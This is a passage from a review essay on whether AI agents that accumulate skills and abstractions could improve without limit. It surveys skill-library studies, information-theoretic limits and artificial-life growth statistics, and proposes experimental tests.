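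A reliable procedure can be the wrong one for the task. Agents misapplied or ignored their skills in 10% of runs. In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, also from August, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared runs of the same task in which only the available skills differed, and identified two kinds of harm. In 125 cases, an agent failed with one skill but succeeded with another or with none. In 182 cases, the agent succeeded both times, but one skill increased both the running time and the number of tokens used, at least doubling one of them.

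In 86 of the 125 failures, the skill was on the right subject, but the agent got a required detail wrong or left it out. For example, a hospital robot with a skill for delivering parcels might leave a parcel at the ward desk when the task requires a nurse's signature. Few of the failures came from obviously irrelevant skills. The most common problem in the 182 slow runs was unnecessary work. In 67 of them, the agent followed a checklist that called for far more checking than the task needed.

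We can't use these numbers to estimate how often skills do harm, because Dong and colleagues set out to collect failures. Most of the 125 failures involve a comparison with a different skill, and only 38 involve a comparison with a run that had no skill. Since each comparison rests on individual runs, some differences may be due to chance. Li and colleagues' results give a better idea of how often skills do harm. Even curated skills lowered the average pass rate on 13 of their 87 tasks, by at most 7.4 points.

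### Finding a skill in a large library

An agent that keeps writing skills will eventually have a large collection to search. Li and colleagues counted 37,000 skills in public collections in January 2026 and now report about 2 million. Many of these skills look alike, and a short description may not be enough to tell them apart.

Jiang and colleagues put the right skills for a SkillsBench task into pools of 5 to 100 skills and measured precision, the share of the skills an agent used that were meant for its task. Average precision fell from 29.6% with 5 skills in the pool to 3.3% with 100. The agents often opened the right skill, but they also opened many others.

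In a separate test, a program used embeddings, much as Voyager does, to choose the skill whose description best matched the task. It chose correctly 93% of the time, even from a pool of 100, when the other skills covered unrelated subjects, but only 53% of the time when they covered similar ones. Similarity between skills therefore reduced accuracy more than the size of the pool did, so an agent that keeps writing variations on its own skills may have trouble choosing the right one.

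The agents' success rate did not drop even though precision fell sharply. It was 36.4% with 5 skills and 39.3% with 100. Related skills may have been good substitutes, or the skills may have made little difference to the outcome. In either case, the agents read skills they did not need.

The number of skills an agent opens is also a poor measure of how much they help. Chen and colleagues rewrote skills for 82 tasks in two layouts with the same content, one a single file and the other a short main file that pointed to several supporting files. Agents opened more than three times as many files with the second layout, but passed only 17 more of 410 trials.

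### The strongest evidence for reuse

Some newer systems address these problems by changing how an agent applies its skills. Yu, Miao and colleagues (2026) object in *SkillLens* that libraries such as Voyager's force an agent to accept or reject each skill as a whole. Their system divides skills into four levels, from general policies down to single actions. A language model decides whether to keep each retrieved part, break it into smaller parts, rewrite it or skip it.

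This raised the success rate in ALFWorld, a simulated household, from 45.00% to 51.31%. The system also revises its library after failures, but it identifies them by comparing its results with known answers, which an agent working alone would often lack. Yu and colleagues consider the amount of computation when they choose revisions, and they prove that adapting a skill takes little computation when only a few of its parts need changing. That is useful, but it doesn't show whether the system would outperform a simpler agent with the same computing budget.

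*Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (Liu, Ming and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger improvement from HASP, which turns recurring mistakes from training tasks into small programs. Each program has one function that determines when to step in and another that changes the agent's next action or adds a warning. For instance, if the agent is about to answer a question before reading the evidence, the program can make it read a source first. The agent doesn't have to recall the skill or choose to follow it.

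Liu and colleagues tested HASP on questions that require web searches, using a fairly small language model with 7 billion parameters. An agent that could run repeated searches answered 31.2% of the questions correctly, and the programs raised this to 51.0%. Accuracy reached 56.2% when a separate teacher model chose among the programs. Skills written as advice did much worse, at 20.5%. Accuracy in mathematics rose far less, from 34.2% to 35.9% without the teacher and to 38.8% with it.

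The search results are the best evidence here that skills made from experience can help with new tasks, because the test questions differed from the ones that produced the skills. They also fit the finding in finance that working programs help more than written instructions. However, the methods in the main comparison do not all use the same amount of computation, so some of the improvement may come from the extra computation. The programs are also closer to good habits than to new concepts that an agent could build on.

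HASP can also train the language model on the corrected behaviour, which allows a rough test of whether a growing library helps. One training method reached 59.3% on the search questions with a fixed library and 60.3% when the system could add new skills during training. A different training method reached 62.5% with the fixed library. Most of HASP's improvement therefore came from its first set of skills and from training, while adding more skills contributed about one percentage point.

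## What evidence would support or refute growth without bound

HASP's small gain from adding skills doesn't show whether such growth could last. Before looking for better evidence, we need to rule out the kinds of growth that are mathematically impossible.

### Ceilings on reward, memory and information

An agent's return on any single task has a ceiling. If each reward is at most 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the return cannot exceed 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. An agent that already earns 99 can gain at most 1 more, however many options it builds. Lasting growth therefore has to mean mastering more and more tasks.

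Memory is limited too. A terabyte holds at most a billion abstractions of a kilobyte each, and once it is full, the agent has to delete or compress an old abstraction to store a new one. Growth without bound is therefore possible only if the agent's memory keeps growing.

An isolated, finite, deterministic system can't keep reaching new states forever. With n bits of memory it has 2ⁿ possible states, so within 2ⁿ steps it must return to an earlier one and repeat itself from then on. Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms*, call a finite system unbounded if it takes longer to repeat than we would expect of an isolated system. They argue that only a system that interacts with its surroundings can do this. For a computer, limited storage matters long before repetition does, since even 300 bits allow more states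 than there are atoms in the observable universe.

A closed program also faces a limit on information. The algorithmic complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Suppose a deterministic program receives no input. We can recreate its state after t steps by running it again and stopping at step t. Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*, express this as a bound:

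K(state after t steps) ≤ K(program) + K(starting state) + K(t) + constant

Describing the number t takes roughly log₂ t bits, which is about 40 bits for a trillion steps. Running the program twice as long adds only about one bit.

### Why the limit on information doesn't limit usefulness

A program can learn a lot by computing on its own, as AlphaZero did. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned from the rules of its games and from playing against itself, without any human data. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that both the rules and the learning algorithm are simple to describe. By the usual measures of information, the trained network therefore contains very little, although it is large and plays at a superhuman level.

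This is because algorithmic complexity doesn't count running time. A short program can recreate AlphaZero's network by repeating all of its training, but a player who has to move within a minute can't wait for that. The network is useful because it stores the results of the computation. An option model also stores computed results, on a smaller scale. A robot could work out everything in its model of "go to the door" from a map of the building and its own driving policy, but the model saves it from having to work this out again.

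Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. In the Game of Life, an observer with unlimited computing power could simulate every cell, but a limited one does better by learning about gliders and other moving patterns, which aren't part of the rules. Epiplexity shows how computation can produce new abstractions from a short program, though it doesn't guarantee that the structure will help with any particular task.

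Computation alone cannot supply facts about the outside world. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) argues that a model trained only on its own output, with no independent signal, cannot systematically gain information about its target. In one case it describes, a model had to infer the criteria for grading conversations. Those criteria drifted during training, so its grading got worse even though the conversations stayed the same.

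An agent that acts in the world can avoid this by checking its predictions against what happens. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) points out that self-play and formal mathematics avoid it too, since the rules of a game or a proof checker can correct the model. The difficult case is an agent whose evaluator also has to improve.

### What undecidability implies

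Hernández-Orozco and colleagues also asked under what conditions a deterministic program would keep producing more complex states. Their basic definition of open-ended evolution requires only that, after any time t, a more complex state eventually appears. This requirement is too easy to satisfy. A program that lists every string of 0s and 1s in order meets it, because some of the longer strings have no short description.

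They therefore define strong open-ended evolution, which also requires that complexity not drop significantly. They measure complexity in ways that give random strings a low score. One such measure, sophistication, divides an object's description into structure and random detail, and counts only the structure. A television screen full of static takes a long description but has almost no sophistication.

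Their main theorem is about systems that are adapted to their environment again and again. A system is adapted when a short program could work out the environment from the system's state. If such a system shows strong open-ended evolution, no algorithm can identify more than a finite number of the times at which it is adapted.

The theorem allows endless growth but makes it unpredictable, since no automatic test could keep recognising the system's successes forever. It covers deterministic systems with infinitely many possible states, and Hernández-Orozco and colleagues prove it for only three measures of complexity. No computer could run their example of strong open-ended evolution, because it requires a general method for telling whether any program will ever stop. The theorem is therefore not evidence that a practical agent could grow forever.

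### Why no finite run can prove the claim

Suppose we count how many different tasks an agent can solve after t days, and two formulas fit the results well:

capped growth: 100t / (t + 100)

uncapped growth: 45.5 × ln(1 + t/50)

The capped curve never reaches 100 tasks, while the uncapped curve eventually passes any number we choose.

| Day | Capped curve | Uncapped curve |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 | 18 |
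| 50 | 33 | 32 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 200 | 67 | 73 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 139 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 241 |

For the first 100 days, the curves differ by less than two tasks, so ordinary variation between runs would hide the difference. By day 1,000 the difference is obvious. But a longer run can only rule out particular limits, because a capped curve with a higher limit could always fit the same results. A plateau doesn't prove that a limit exists either, since the agent might make a breakthrough after a long pause.

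Growth that slows can also be either bounded or unbounded. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a model that trains on its own output gains less from each round than from the one before, and that outside data can raise the gain again. But shrinking gains can add up to an unlimited total, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does.

Biologists have faced the same problem with real data. In a long-running experiment, 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* have been evolving since 1988 in flasks, under conditions that researchers keep as constant as they can. The researchers measure fitness by how fast the bacteria grow in competition with a reference strain. After 50,000 generations, a capped curve and an uncapped one both fitted the fitness record well, though the uncapped one fitted better. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and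 variability in fitness trajectories*, tested both curves against new measurements from nine of the populations. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, fitness rose by 5.1%, compared with the 1.3% predicted by the capped curve and the 3.9% predicted by the uncapped one.

The capped curve allowed a further gain of only about 4.3% after generation 40,000, however long the experiment continued. The bacteria apparently gained more than that in 20,000 generations, though the margin is too small to be statistically convincing. A curve with a higher limit could still fit. Lenski and colleagues conclude only that adaptation can continue indefinitely "or at least for a long time".

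One of the excluded populations had evolved the ability to feed on citrate, which had been in the flasks all along. No one could have predicted this from the population's earlier fitness.

The bacteria kept improving in a nearly constant environment, which also gives some reason to doubt that lasting growth needs new problems. But they are only an analogy for learning agents, and their later gains were small.

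Growth can seem to level off on one measure but not on another. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* (Fink and Manhart, 2026) compared fitness per generation with fitness per cycle, the period between one supply of food and the next. In a simulated population, fitness per cycle levelled off while fitness per generation kept rising. In the *E. coli* experiment, both measures showed the same overall trend, but they ranked the populations differently at almost every point. Researchers testing an agent could run into the same problem if they measured its progress per day in one study and per unit of computing in another, so they should choose the measure before the run starts.

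### Six tests and what each view predicts

Researchers could test agents using the bacterial study as a model. They could fit curves with and without an upper limit to the early results, publish the predictions, and then extend the run to ten times its length. To find out why the agent is growing, they would also need six narrower tests.

The agent needs **an unending stream of tasks**, graded by something outside the agent. For the hospital robot, the stream might keep adding wards, equipment and kinds of errand. For comparison, an identical robot would get the same computing power and hours of practice in a hospital that doesn't change. Researchers should test both robots on tasks they haven't practised. They should also measure difficulty separately, perhaps by the number of primitive actions in the shortest known solution, since the number of solved tasks might rise only because the tasks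 were getting easier.

Researchers should compare an agent that builds options with a flat agent that has the same experience and total computing, including whatever the first agent uses for failed options, models and searching its library. LEGO-Prover's apparent lead disappeared under this kind of comparison. Researchers should repeat it with several budgets, because the benefit of options may take time to outweigh the computing they use. A constant lead would show that options help, but if their benefits compound, the lead should grow. They should also try flat networks of several sizes, since a small one might fail for lack of capacity.

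Researchers could test whether an agent's later abstractions help it by saving its library on days 100, 200, 400 and 800, giving each saved library to a separate copy of the day-800 agent, and testing the copies on tasks that none of them had seen. Each copy should first practice briefly with its library, because the day-800 network might do badly with an old library only because it was trained with the new one. If the day-100 library then worked as well as the day-800 one, the abstractions from the last 700 days added nothing.

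**Reuse and depth.** Berlot-Attwell and colleagues count a lemma as reused n times if it appears in n + 1 proofs, and the same rule works for options. Researchers should also record what the agent retrieves. Some problems LEGO-Prover solved shared no retrieved lemmas with any other problem, so the prover could not have reused anything there. To test for useful depth, researchers can delete a lower layer and measure how much computing the agent needs to build the upper layer without it. Counting layers isn't enough, because an agent can put "go to the door" inside another option that does nothing more.

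Later abstractions may take more computing time to find simply because they solve harder problems, so researchers should measure how long an agent takes to find each one both with its existing library of abstractions and with an empty library. Suppose the tenth useful abstraction takes 100 hours of computing with the existing library and 500 without it, while the fortieth takes 1,000 hours with the library and 50,000 without it. The time with the library has risen tenfold, but the library now makes the search 50 times faster instead of 5, which is good evidence of compounding.

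The amount of computing each abstraction takes still matters in practice. If each one took twice as much as the one before, an agent with a million times more computing could build only about 20 more abstractions. Growth like that would have no upper limit, but it would soon be too slow to be useful.

**No human-supplied features.** Much of the evidence for abstractions comes from agents that had human help, such as the hallway features in Sutton's gridworlds, the coordinates in the Ant tasks and the function `map` in DreamCoder's starting language. Researchers should remove these aids one at a time and then all together. Whether growth later levelled off would matter more than a slower start. The test is hardest to run on language models, because their training text is full of human abstractions. Games with invented rules would reduce the problem, but a clean test would need an agent that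 had never learned from human text.

The following predictions are inferences from each side's arguments, so its supporters might dispute some of them.

| Test | Sutton | Researchers in open-endedness | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unending task stream | Growth continues in any sufficiently rich world, even if nobody adds tasks | Growth continues with the stream and stops in the unchanging hospital | Growth depends on experience and network size, with or without options |
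| Flat agent with equal computing | The agent with options takes the lead, and its lead widens | Both agents stall when new problems run out | The flat agent does as well or better |
| Frozen libraries | Later libraries keep doing better on new tasks | Later libraries do better only if the agent met new kinds of problem in between | The date makes little difference |
| Reuse and depth | Both keep rising, and upper layers depend on lower ones | Both rise with new kinds of problem, then level off | Reuse is rare, or deleting layers does little harm |
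| Cost of the next abstraction | The library saves a growing share of the cost | The savings stop growing when new problems run out | The savings don't cover the cost of the library |
| No human-supplied features | A slower start, then continued growth | Growth continues if suitable problems keep arriving | A large flat network needs the features less than an agent with options does |

A plateau would count strongly against Sutton only if computing power, memory and the supply of learnable tasks were all still growing when it appeared. AdA's plateau doesn't meet this condition because its designers fixed its network size and range of tasks. Long-lasting growth in a fixed world with no other learners would be the most damaging result for researchers in open-endedness. The most damaging result for sceptics would be agents with options outperforming flat networks of every size by a margin that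 kept growing.

AI companies' reports that their models are speeding up AI development do not test the claim, because that development also involves people, new hardware and retraining. Development could get faster every year without any agent building new abstractions on its own earlier ones.

### Measures from artificial life

Researchers in artificial life have been trying to detect unbounded growth since the 1990s, mainly with statistics that Mark Bedau and colleagues devised for evolving systems. Standish, in *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics*, describes three of them. We can apply them to a skill library by treating each skill as a species and each use of it as an individual:

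- **Diversity** is the number of skills in the library.
- **Mean cumulative activity** is the amount of use that an average skill has built up over its lifetime, after subtracting what chance would produce.
- **New activity** is the number of skills whose use has recently passed a threshold, divided by diversity.

Researchers estimate the effect of chance by running a neutral shadow, a copy of the system without natural selection. In his simulated ecology, Standish applied the same population changes to the shadow species but shuffled them at random. Real and shadow species had similar levels of activity up to about 50 individuals, so he counted a species as successful only above that number. For a skill library, the shadow could assign each use to a random skill, which would show how many uses a skill needs before luck is an unlikely explanation.

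Bedau sorts systems into four classes. In the most open-ended class, diversity grows without bound and new activity never stops. When Standish wrote, around 2000, no artificial system that Bedau had tested belonged to this class, but the fossil record did.

Outside events can make growth look more open-ended than it is. Standish very roughly estimates that one supercontinent breaking up into six continents could have multiplied the number of species by 3.5, because species on separate continents evolve mostly independently. A robot's library might likewise grow because someone gave the robot more memory or opened another ward, so researchers should record such changes.

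The version of the statistic matters as well. *Flow-Lenia* (2025), a study of a simulated world of moving patterns, compares two of them. Count-based activity keeps growing for as long as a component survives. Non-neutral activity grows only when a component becomes more common:

non-neutral activity = Σ (p(t) − p(t−1))²

Here p(t) is a component's share of the whole at time t, and the sum includes only increases. Suppose "go to the door" always accounts for half of all skill use. Its count-based activity keeps rising, but it adds nothing to the non-neutral total. A new skill that goes from 0 to 20% of all use between two measurements adds 0.2², or 0.04. If researchers measure twice as often and see two rises of 10 points, the same skill adds only 0.02. The total therefore depends on the measuring interval, as *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) notes,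 and researchers can compare two agents only if they measure both at the same intervals.

*Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) defends Bedau's classification as the best available test of unbounded evolution. To pass this test, a system must always show new activity, and either its diversity or its mean cumulative activity must grow without bound. But the paper acknowledges that these statistics do not show whether new components build on earlier ones. An agent could therefore score well by collecting thousands of unrelated skills.

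The statistics have a practical advantage over Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness because they require no observer, only a record of which skills the agent used and when. They would therefore be an easy way to find agents worth putting through the tests that take more work.
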